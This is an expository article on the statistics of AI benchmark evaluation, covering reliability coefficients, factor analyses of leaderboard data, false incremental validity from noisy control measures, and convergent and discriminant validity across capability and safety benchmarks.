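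An evaluator cannot judge a grader's accuracy from any of these coefficients. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that marked responses against yes-or-no criteria, and 0.5231 for verdicts with no marking errors. KR-20 depends on the design of the criteria, the number of grading mistakes and how those mistakes cluster, so a single value cannot separate these effects.

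Repeated runs measure little besides prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers when it is given the same questions again. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave a questionnaire to 25 models repeatedly and found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. According to the paper, these correlations indicate how stable those 25 models' answers are, not whether the traits it identified would reappear in other models. Rerunning the same questions also doesn't measure the error that comes from using those questions rather than others.

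Some published reliability figures describe consistency within a single model rather than differences among models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that many studies treat one model as a population of varied responses and check how consistently a test measures it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports split-half correlations averaging 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These correlations show how consistently irrelevant context disturbs a given model more on some questions than on others. A test could do well on either measure and still rank models badly.

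Generalizability theory handles several sources of error together. The evaluator has every model answer every question under several prompts, with several graders, and estimates how much variance comes from each source and each combination. A prompt that costs every model three points does no harm to a ranking. One that costs only some of them three points does, so the error consists of the interactions with models. For q questions, p prompts and j graders, a simple version of the coefficient is

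G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × question)/q + V(model × prompt)/p + V(model × grader)/j]

where V stands for variance. Once the evaluator has these estimates, she can work out whether a second prompt would help more than another thousand questions.

This G measures relative reliability, which concerns rankings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes it from absolute reliability, which also counts as error any shift common to everything measured. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts for thirteen qualities, such as sentiment. The average of the seven had a mean relative reliability of 0.84, but its absolute reliability was markedly weaker. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to 0.84 gives a relative reliability of roughly 0.43 for a single grader. A leaderboard can ignore a grader's overall leniency only if it uses that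 grader throughout.

### The same test among more similar models

Reliability belongs to a test in a population, not to a test alone, because the true variance in the formula is the variance among whichever models took the test. An approximation called KR-21 makes this easy to see. It needs only the number of questions k, the mean accuracy p, and the variance v of the observed accuracies across models:

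KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × [1 − p(1 − p)/(kv)]

Suppose the planning test has 200 questions and the mean accuracy is 0.5. The error variance is then 0.5 × 0.5/200, or 0.00125, so the standard deviation of the error is about 3.5 percentage points.

| Group of models | Standard deviation of accuracy | Observed variance | Share due to error | KR-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new, small and large | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 12.5% | 0.88 |
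| Frontier only | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 78% | 0.22 |

The questions are the same in both rows, and so is the amount of error. The frontier models simply differ less from one another.

KR-21 assumes that every answer is right or wrong, that the questions all measure one ability and are equally hard, and that a model's luck on one question is unrelated to its luck on the next. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes KR-21 too low because it treats differences in difficulty shared by all the models as error. KR-20 allows for these differences. If the proportion of models answering correctly had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, KR-20 would be 0.92 for the mixed group and 0.50 for the frontier group. Questions that share some quirk make both coefficients too high. The frontier group would also probably average well above 0.5 on a test that suited the mixed group, which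 would reduce the error variance and perhaps the spread of scores too. The figure of 0.22 is therefore not an estimate for a real benchmark, but reliability is very likely to be lower for the frontier group than for the mixed group.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability in the frontier group from 0.22 back to 0.88 would take a test about 26 times as long, or some 5,200 questions. Even that might not be enough, because the true scores in this group have a standard deviation of only about 1.9 points. If prompt wording changed each model's accuracy by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability under a single prompt would stay below 0.5 however many questions the team added.

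Estimates of how well real benchmarks separate models are unstable. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calculated separation scores for a set of benchmarks. For AIME 2024, a small set of competition mathematics problems, the score's 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 1.19. The paper attributes this wide range to the score's sensitivity to which models were evaluated.

### Repeatable differences that are not general capability

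A benchmark can be very reliable and still be a poor measure of general capability. We can write a model's score as

score = general capability + specific part + error

Specific variance, the variance of the middle term, comes from repeatable score differences that are not due to the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, scores on a set of science questions depend partly on how much chemistry a model knows and how well it follows the required answer format. These differences recur on every rerun, so they count as true variance in reliability estimates.

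A benchmark with 10,000 questions might have a reliability of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.76 with general capability. General capability would then account for 0.76², or 58%, of the variance in its scores. Another 40% would be reliable but unrelated to general capability, and the remaining 2% would be error. Doubling the number of questions would remove about half of the error without reducing the 40%.

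*AI Cartography* tries to separate these parts in real data. It covers 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard up to March 2025, with answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The main method is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which questions depend on which abilities, then checks how well each specification reproduces the correlations among answers. The paper compares six structures. One has a single general ability. Three have a separate ability for each benchmark, and these abilities are uncorrelated, correlate freely, or correlate because a general ability influences each of them. The fifth is a bifactor model, in which every answer depends directly on general ability and on an ability specific to its benchmark, and none of these abilities correlate. The sixth is the same except that the benchmark abilities can correlate with one another.

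The study repeatedly drew small random sets of questions, fitted all six structures, and used each to predict held-back answers. Its preferred structure is the plain bifactor model. The main evidence for that model is its fit to the correlations. It scored 0.84 on a standard index where 1 is a perfect fit, while the model with uncorrelated abilities scored 0.34. These two models predicted held-back answers about equally well. The correlated bifactor model fitted slightly better than the plain one, at 0.89, but predicted much worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise. All six scored below 0.95, the conventional threshold for a good fit.

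Some of the misfit comes from dependence among questions. A factor model assumes that an AI model's answers to two questions are unrelated once its abilities are known. *AI Cartography* found pairs of questions that stayed related under all six structures, including pairs from different benchmarks. A habit such as careless answer formatting would produce this pattern, because the model would lose points on every question with a strict format. Alpha does not separate shared habits from shared abilities, so this dependence makes a benchmark look more reliable than it is. In the same study, randomly shuffling questions among the benchmarks and refitting the bifactor model lowered the fit only from 0.84 to about 0.80. Benchmark names evidently explain rather little of the variation that general ability does not explain.

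The reliability of each benchmark's ability estimate changed a good deal once the bifactor model had separated out general ability:

| Benchmark | What it tests | General ability left in | General ability separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Following checkable instructions | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.69 | 0.29 |
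| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | Multi-step informal reasoning | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These figures are too low for the full benchmarks because they come from small sets of questions. The differences between columns matter more than the absolute values. Most of what MMLU-Pro measured consistently was general ability, while much of what IF-Eval measured consistently was specific to that benchmark. Tuning choices seem to explain much of this specific ability. Entries that used a chat template, which usually goes with instruction tuning, scored much higher on the ability specific to IF-Eval and lower on the one specific to MuSR.

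*AI Cartography* also used generalizability theory to divide the variance in leaderboard scores. The benchmark accounted for 43%, which reflects only differences in difficulty and doesn't affect rankings. The contributor, roughly the account that submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for architecture and 1.9% for the type of tuning and deployment. Most of the rest came from interactions, and 15% was residual. Contributors differ in their data and training recipes, so their share is not just random noise. It counts as error when comparing architectures, but as true variance when choosing among the submitted models.

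The paper gives a formula for the reliability of the six-benchmark average but no value. Its variance shares imply a reliability of about 0.85 for the average and about 0.48 for a single benchmark, if all variance tied to a model's recorded characteristics counts as true variance and the residual counts as error. The residual probably includes some real differences between models, so both figures may be too low.

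Adding model size to the analysis cut the residual variance by 36%, so size accounted for a good part of what looked like noise. In a further analysis that controlled for contributor and tuning, general ability and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro rose steadily with size, while the other specific abilities barely changed.

When *AI Cartography* re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, the new ranking correlated 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%. The paper attributes this to noise in the evaluation, which would affect ranks more when scores at the top are close, as in the frontier group above. Some of the change must also come from ranking the models on a different measure, since a model that ranked highly because of its IF-Eval score would drop even if that score were reliable. The size of the general factor is also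 uncertain, because bifactor models tend to overestimate it in human data and nobody knows whether they do the same with language models.

### What a control measure needs

How well an index controls for general capability depends on the share of its variance that comes from general capability, which is the squared correlation between the two. Reliability is only an upper limit on this share, because reliable variance can also include variance specific to the tests in the index. Both specific variance and measurement error lower the share, which leaves some general capability that the planning test can pick up.

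Adding different benchmarks to an index improves its measurement of general capability more than adding questions to one benchmark. If general capability accounts for 58% of the variance in each benchmark, and the remaining variance is unrelated across benchmarks, the Spearman–Brown formula applies with benchmarks in place of questions. General capability then accounts for 73% of the variance in an average of two benchmarks, 87% for five and 93% for ten.

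However, the specific parts are often related. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined, grading by a language model was a better predictor of which benchmarks would correlate than the concepts they were supposed to measure. If ten benchmarks all used the same language model as a grader, their average would keep any advantage some models have with that grader, and the average could still have excellent split-half reliability.

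## How a noisy control produces a false increment

In the invented example, the planning test's increment comes entirely from general capability that the index missed. The team can't see the structure that produces its numbers. True planning ability correlates 0.8 with true general capability, which correlates 0.8 with success on long tasks. Among models with exactly the same general capability, better planners do no better on long tasks. The planning test and the index each have a reliability of 0.8, and their errors are random.

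These facts determine every correlation that the team observed. A test with a reliability of 0.8 has scores that correlate √0.8 with the true scores, so

r(ZY) = √0.8 × 0.8 = 0.716

r(XZ) = √0.8 × 0.8 × √0.8 = 0.640

r(XY) = √0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.572

The team computed a partial correlation of 0.21 from these, but it is zero for the abilities themselves. The claim of incremental validity therefore holds for the scores but not for the abilities.

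General capability is a confounder here because it makes planning and long-task success correlate even though neither affects the other. If the analyst controls for an imperfect measure of general capability, some of its influence remains, which is called residual confounding.

### What the regression fails to remove

Write δ for the correlation between the two true abilities, ρ for the correlation between general capability and the outcome, and rel(X) and rel(Z) for the two reliabilities. If planning adds nothing, then

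r(XY) = √rel(X) · δρ

r(XZ) · r(ZY) = √rel(X) · δρ · rel(Z)

The numerator of the partial correlation is the first line minus the second, which is

r(XY) · [1 − rel(Z)]

So the regression subtracts only a fraction of the correlation between X and Y, equal to the control's reliability. In the team's analysis, it subtracts 80% of 0.572, and the remaining 20% is the 0.114 the team reported as new information. If the index were perfectly reliable, the regression would subtract the whole correlation.

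Suppose two models tie on the index, but one scores a standard deviation higher on the planning test. Because index scores are partly luck and planning is correlated with general capability, the better planner is probably the more capable model and was unluckier on the index. Under the hidden structure, its expected general capability is 0.24 standard deviations higher, and its expected success on long tasks is 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19 standard deviations higher. When all the variables are standardised, 0.19 is the weight on the planning score in the regression.

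Matching models on their index scores would not fully remove the false increment. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, pointed out that matched groups, analysis of covariance and partial correlation all correct too little for a confounder when its measure is unreliable. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design*, complained that many researchers in the literature had failed to notice this.

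Supply Side Liberal's *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression Only Partially Controls* (2019) gives a formula for how much control a noisy measure provides. In a large sample, the coefficient on the focal test is a weighted average of what it would be with a perfect control and what it would be with no control at all. The weight on perfect control is

signal / (signal + noise)

where the signal is the variance in the true control that the other predictors can't explain, and the noise is the variance of the control's error. If true general capability has a variance of 1, planning scores leave 0.488 of it unexplained, and the error variance of the index is 0.25. The weight is then 0.488/0.738, or 0.66. The coefficient would be 0.572 with no control and zero with a perfect one, so the team gets 0.34 × 0.572, which is again 0.19.

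An index with a reliability of 0.8 thus removes only about two-thirds of the confounding from general capability that a perfect index would remove. It removes even less when the focal test follows general capability more closely, because less of the test's variation is then independent of general capability. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where benchmarks tend to follow general capability very closely.

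Supply Side Liberal also counts any departure from the intended construct as noise, so specific variance in the index biases the increment just as measurement error does. For example, the index could be perfectly reliable but get only 80% of its variance from general capability. If the other 20% were unrelated to planning scores and long-task success, the team would get the same false increment of 0.21.

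Some confounding can remain even without measurement error. Vanhove (2015), in *Controlling for confounding variables in correlational research*, notes that an ordinary regression assumes a straight-line relation between the control and the outcome. If success on long tasks stays near zero until models are fairly capable and then rises steeply, a straight line will fit badly, and a planning test whose scores follow a similar curve could predict some of what the line misses.

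### Ice cream and swimming pools

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with invented data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and neither affects the other, but they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature correctly reduces this to −0.02. When they control instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.33 (p < 0.001). They repeat the simulation 10,000 times and find a spurious partial correlation in 92% of runs.

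They also calculated how often a regression would show a significant increment when the true increment was zero. With a standard test, this should happen 5% of the time. In the table, the focal test and the control have the same reliability, and the confounder correlates equally with the focal ability and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation with the confounder | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
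|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

AI benchmarks often correlate with one another more strongly than anything in this table, so the tolerable-looking rates for small samples may not apply to them. In the invented example, where the correlations and reliabilities are all 0.8, the team has about a 56% chance of a significant result with 100 models, according to a standard approximation. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) estimated a false-positive rate of 52% in a very similar simulation, with 100 cases, correlations of 0.85 and reliabilities of 0.8.

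A false positive becomes more likely as the sample grows. By the same approximation, the planning team has a 20% chance of one with 30 models and a 99% chance with 400, because the standard error shrinks towards zero while the partial correlation settles at 0.21. A larger sample reduces the risk that an association is due to luck in the choice of models, but the association between these two sets of scores is real. The team would be wrong about the reason for it, which a larger sample can't correct.

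Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. With very reliable tests, the regression can remove nearly all the confounding. With very unreliable ones, all the observed correlations are so weak that hardly anything reaches significance, true or false. The decline at the low end depends on the focal test getting noisier along with the control. If only the control gets noisier, the false increment keeps growing. Here are the false partial correlations for the invented example under both conditions:

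| Reliability | Both tests have this reliability | Only the index does (planning test at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An evaluator with a carefully built new benchmark and a hastily assembled index is in the position of the last column.

### Three arguments that rely on the regression

The planning team relied on the argument for predictive utility, whose only stated premise is the increment in scores. A conclusion about constructs also requires an assumption that almost nobody writes down, that holding the Z scores constant holds the construct behind them constant. Westfall and Yarkoni find that the false-positive rate is 5% if the control is measured without error, or if the confounder is unrelated to the focal ability or to the outcome. Otherwise the rate is above 5% and approaches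 100% as the sample grows.

The argument for separable constructs is that if X and Z each predict Y when the analyst controls for the other, they measure distinct constructs, each useful in its own right. Psychologists have argued this way for multiple intelligences and for a distinction between explicit and implicit attitudes. An AI researcher might do the same after finding that a reasoning benchmark and a planning benchmark both significantly predict an outcome in the same regression.

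But two noisy tests of a single ability will also both stay significant if the sample is large enough, because each adds information about the ability that the other misses through measurement error. Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.8 and the ability correlates 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that the analyst will wrongly conclude that the tests measure two constructs more than 65% of the time. In small samples with reliable tests, the rate can fall below 1%, since the tests overlap so much that the regression can't separate their effects.

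The planning example is slightly different because planning and general capability are distinct there, with a correlation of 0.8 rather than 1. Someone who used this argument would be right that there are two abilities but wrong that both help with long tasks.

In the argument for improved measurement, an analyst enters an old and a new test of the same construct into a regression, finds that only the new one is significant, and concludes that the new one is better. Westfall and Yarkoni cite researchers who defended a new shame scale partly on the grounds that it predicted symptoms of depression in a regression where an older scale did not.

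This argument fails even if both tests are free of error. A p-value of 0.04 for the new test and 0.06 for the old one are almost equally strong evidence, but only the first counts as significant. The analyst needs to test the difference between the two partial correlations directly.

When the two tests are equally good, the false-positive rate rises with sample size to a maximum that is typically between 50% and 65%, then falls towards zero. The rate is roughly the chance that exactly one test reaches significance. If each test does so with probability p, and the two results are independent, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. Overlapping tests explain some of the same variance, so a stronger result for one tends to come with a weaker result for the other, and this can push the rate above 50%. In a very large sample, both tests are significant, so nobody can argue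 from a difference in significance.

### Noise elsewhere

Noise in the control can create a false increment, although many researchers think measurement error only weakens results, so that a finding which survives it must be especially solid. That view is reasonable for noise in the focal test. Random error there pulls the estimated effect towards zero, and *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) notes that the significance test stays valid, if conservative. Independent noise in the outcome also weakens the partial correlation. Neither kind can create an increment if the control is measured without error.

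When the control is noisy, measuring the other variables more precisely makes a false positive more likely. In a second set of simulations, with 500 cases and correlations of 0.5 with the confounder, Sorjonen and colleagues varied the reliability of the control separately from that of the focal test and the outcome. The risk was greatest when the control was unreliable and the other two were reliable, reaching an estimated 78% with a reliability of 0.4 for the control and 0.8 for the others. Westfall and Yarkoni likewise find that as a control gets noisier, it usually becomes easier to get a significant result for a focal test measured without error.

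This gives benchmark builders a bad incentive. If the planning team removed all measurement error from its test but left the index unchanged, the false partial correlation would rise from 0.21 to 0.26. The team would probably take the increase as confirmation.

### When the bias goes the other way

So far the bias has always favoured the focal test, because all the variables have correlated positively. But leaving out a confounder can make an effect look larger or smaller, and a noisy control can do the same, because it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it would be without that control.

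Greenwood, Gilthorpe and Cade (2006), in *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, simulated both cases. They set the true effect of the variable of interest to 1 and correlated that variable at either 0.5 or −0.5 with a confounder that raised the outcome.

| Reliability of the confounder's measure | Mean estimate, correlation 0.5 | Mean estimate, correlation −0.5 |
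|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Random noise in a control can make another measurement's estimated effect smaller, larger or hardly different. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, found all three results when they added noise to the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease and estimated how well certain measurements predicted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. With diastolic blood pressure as the noisy control, the estimated effect of systolic pressure was smaller. It was larger when the noisy control was a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. Noise in systolic pressure, when used as a control, hardly changed the estimated effect of artery wall thickness.

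The bias could be downward in AI safety research, where some desirable behaviour gets worse as models become more capable. In the data from Ren and colleagues, moral knowledge rose with capability and resistance to sycophancy fell. Even if moral knowledge did help models resist sycophancy, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it doesn't, because controlling for a noisy capability index would remove only part of the negative association that capability creates between the two.

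Several noisy controls are harder to reason about than one, because an error in one changes the weights on all the others. Zhu and Burgess (2022), in *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures*, used genetic data to estimate how body mass index and waist-to-hip ratio each affect heart disease. Measurement error led to an overestimate of the effect of body mass index and an underestimate of the effect of waist-to-hip ratio. If the planning team controlled for both general capability and a model's tendency to refuse tasks, noise in the capability index would inflate the planning effect. Noise in the refusal measure might deflate it, if the models that refuse more were also better planners. The team would need estimates of both reliabilities and of the correlations involved to tell whether the net effect was inflation or deflation.

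Errors that two measures share can also bias the result in either direction. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) notes that the direction depends on the form of the error and on how the predictors are related. In the invented example, suppose the planning test and the index used the same language model as a grader, so that their errors correlated at 0.5. Controlling for the index would then remove some of the planning test's error along with the confounding, and the false partial correlation would drop from 0.21 to 0.09. If the errors correlated at 0.8, it would be zero. Above that it would be negative, and the team might wrongly conclude that planning ability is a handicap.

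Errors shared by the focal test and the outcome, by contrast, inflate the increment. The planning test and the long tasks might run in the same agent software, and some models might lose points on both because they handle its tool format badly. If this added 0.05 to the correlation between the two, the partial correlation would rise from 0.21 to 0.31. Even controlling for a perfect measure of general capability would not remove this increase, because the shared errors are unrelated to general capability.

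### Does a forecaster need to care?

Noise in the control doesn't matter to someone who only wants forecasts, because they will only ever have observed scores to work with. In a dispute over a test of implicit racial attitudes, the psychology blog Replication Index calls it a mistake to correct for random measurement error when discussing incremental predictive validity. This is right for the score-level claim. In the invented example, the planning test does raise R² by 2.2 percentage points, and it would do so again in a large new sample of models of the same kind.

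But a forecaster who knew where the increment came from could do better by adding a second general index instead of the planning test. If the second index were as reliable as the first and had independent errors, it would raise R² by 5.7 points, more than twice what the planning test adds. With a perfect measure of general capability, R² would reach 64%, and the planning test would add nothing.

The forecast would also become inaccurate if developers began to train models for planning. Under the hidden structure, a model trained specifically for planning would score higher on the planning test but do no better on long tasks, so the regression would overestimate its success. The forecaster can ignore the ability-level claim only while planning scores relate to general capability as they did in the original sample.

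### Estimating the effect instead

Another reply is that the problem comes from significance testing. In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman dislikes the idea of false-positive rates because he doesn't believe effects are ever exactly zero. On that view, researchers should estimate how large an increment is, not test whether it exists. But he agrees with Westfall and Yarkoni that residual confounding is a real problem.

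Yarkoni replied under the post that he and Westfall had used the language of false positives mainly to get other researchers to listen, and that the same problem arises in estimation. In an example from their paper, the true partial correlation is 0.01, the confounder correlates 0.7 with both the focal ability and the outcome, and both tests have a reliability of 0.4. With 100 cases, the average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40. An analyst who reported the estimate and its interval without mentioning significance would still be badly wrong about the size of the effect.

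Bayesian methods don't avoid this problem by themselves. In an earlier post about the same paper, Gelman explains that an analyst can model measurement error directly in a Bayesian analysis, but concedes that most people don't bother. Yarkoni replies that once they do, it becomes surprisingly difficult to draw conclusions about incremental validity, whether the analysis is Bayesian or frequentist.

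The planning team could take Gelman's advice and report only its estimate of 0.21, with the interval from 0.02 to 0.39. That interval excludes the true value for the abilities, which is zero, and testing more models would only narrow it around 0.21.

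## When two tests measure the same thing

The noisy index in the invented example produced a false increment even though planning and general capability were separate abilities. A new test can also fail more simply, by measuring an ability that existing tests already cover under another name. Its builder may still see a significant increment, because two noisy tests of the same ability can each improve a regression's predictions. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the planning test measures planning, and that planning is different from what the other tests measure.

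Psychologists look for convergent validity, which is agreement between different tests of the same construct. In Kearns's AI example, if the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Psychologists also look for discriminant validity, which is evidence that tests meant to measure different constructs actually do so.

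### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant validity together. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A multiple-choice planning test measures planning, but its scores also depend on how well a model handles multiple-choice questions. To separate the two influences, the evaluator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates the correlations between all the scores.

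Here is an invented matrix for planning and factual recall. Each ability has a multiple-choice test and a free-response test marked by a language model. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Planning, multiple choice | Recall, multiple choice | Planning, free response | Recall, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Recall, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
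| Planning, free response | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Recall, free response | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

In each test, the ability it is named for accounts for 50% of the variance, the format for 30% and random error for 20%. Planning ability and recall ability correlate at 0.6, and the formats are unrelated to each other and to the abilities. Two planning tests in different formats then correlate at 0.50. A planning test and a recall test correlate at 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 if their formats differ. If they share a format, the variance from that format raises the correlation to 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

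Campbell and Fiske wanted tests of one trait by different methods to correlate clearly above zero, and the planning tests do, at 0.50. They also wanted this correlation to exceed the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method, which is 0.30 here. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, but that is 0.60, so the planning tests fail this criterion. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the evaluator uses, but checking this requires at least three traits.

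An evaluator who had only the multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.60 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the format. High reliability wouldn't help, because the format affects every repetition of the test. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between them.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts used different methods (memory, comprehension and vocabulary), and their average correlation with one another was 0.28. Their average correlation with parts of an ordinary mental alertness test that used a different method from this set was 0.33. Because the social intelligence parts correlated slightly more with a test of something else than with each other, Campbell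 and Fiske concluded that the results did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes the standard AI leaderboard as one trait measured by one method. It proposes repeating tests with paraphrased questions, in other languages, and with the model assigned a persona. This would expose sensitivity to wording, but if the answer format and grader stayed the same, an evaluator could still mistake the effect of the format or grader for an ability.

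### Shared names and shared abilities

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that tests with the same label measure the same construct, and the jangle fallacy to assume that tests with different labels measure different constructs. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness". A builder commits the jangle fallacy by assuming that the new planning test measures a separate ability when it measures only general reasoning. A builder who commits the jingle fallacy may control for an old test called "planning" and wrongly assume that this controls for whatever the new one measures.

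*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" that correlated only 0.21 in one investigation and 0.15 in another. The readers were all average or better, which probably lowered the correlations, but the tests still can't have been interchangeable for readers like these.

Researchers can check whether tests with the same label measure the same ability by comparing how well a one-ability model and a two-ability model fit the scores. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* did this for six tests of "attention control", three traditional and three newer. A model with separate abilities for the traditional and newer tests fitted significantly better than a model with a single ability, both when people first took the tests and when they retook them. The two abilities were correlated, so the shared label was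 not wholly misleading.

Researchers can also check whether two tests measure the same thing by comparing how each correlates with outside measures. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends stating which outside measures should correlate equally with both tests and which should not, then testing those differences. If a planning test and a reasoning test measure one ability equally reliably, they should predict agent success, coding skill and everything else about equally well. If one test is less reliable, it would correlate more weakly with all of them, which could be mistaken for a difference in what the tests measure.

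### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

AI benchmarks rarely form a complete matrix, because nobody planned them as a set. Desai and colleagues therefore adapted the two criteria to groups of benchmarks. They assigned each of their 56 benchmarks to one of eleven concepts, based mostly on what its builders said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks covered capability concepts such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. Benchmarks that share a concept should rank models similarly and agree less with benchmarks for other concepts. Comparing groups avoids using any single benchmark as the standard, which helps because hardly any have been shown to be valid.

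The 53 models came from 31 families. Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks with formatting problems and another four on which the best model barely beat the median one, leaving 48.

Apart from summarisation, the benchmarks did not group by capability concept. Among the rest, pairs with the same concept correlated no more strongly on average than pairs with different ones. Desai and colleagues found a similar result in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-back answers using either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for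 two reasoning benchmarks, so a reasoning benchmark was no easier to distinguish from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because general capability could raise scores on both and the analysis did not control for it. But someone who reports that a reasoning benchmark adds predictive information beyond a knowledge benchmark can't cite the benchmarks' different names as evidence that they measure two abilities.

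Many safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and safety detection often correlated near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same concept. Because a concept like bias may cover several things that need not correlate, Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built. But "we controlled for bias" could describe very different analyses, depending on the benchmark.

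Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) seemed the most distinct. They correlated at −0.42 on average, and modelling them as separate abilities rather than one raised AUC by 0.062. But a single trait, caution, could produce much of this pattern, since a more cautious model refuses more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. Desai and colleagues note that their one-ability model cannot represent an inverse relation, so the gain in AUC may overstate how separate the concepts are.

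They also tested some benchmarks individually. BBQ presents short social scenes and asks questions the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is a problem because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a similar margin.

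### How much of the agreement comes from the format?

In a regression on pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether both or neither used a language model as a grader predicted their correlation better than whether they shared a concept. The coefficient was 0.526 for a match in grading and −0.058 for a shared concept.

This is weaker evidence of a grading effect than it appears, because nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a language model as grader and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. The grader variable therefore mostly separates refusal from capability. If refusal differs from capability while reasoning and comprehension resemble each other, the grader will be a better predictor than the concept in the regression, even if graders have no influence on the rankings. Replacing the grader on four benchmarks with another language model did not change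 the result. That fits this explanation, but it would also be expected if the two graders made the same mistakes.

The bias benchmarks provide better evidence because several of them score race and gender separately. These scores form something close to a real multitrait-multimethod matrix, with each benchmark as a method. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias was at most 0.28. Some models may be biased about both race and gender, which would explain part of the correlation within each benchmark but not the low correlation between benchmarks.

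### Removing general capability from physical-AI benchmarks

Desai and colleagues suggest that future work remove the first principal component of the benchmark correlations. If that component were estimated from the same benchmarks, the residuals would have the built-in negative correlations that affected Krakauer's analysis. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) avoided this problem in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* by estimating general capability from benchmarks outside the set they audited.

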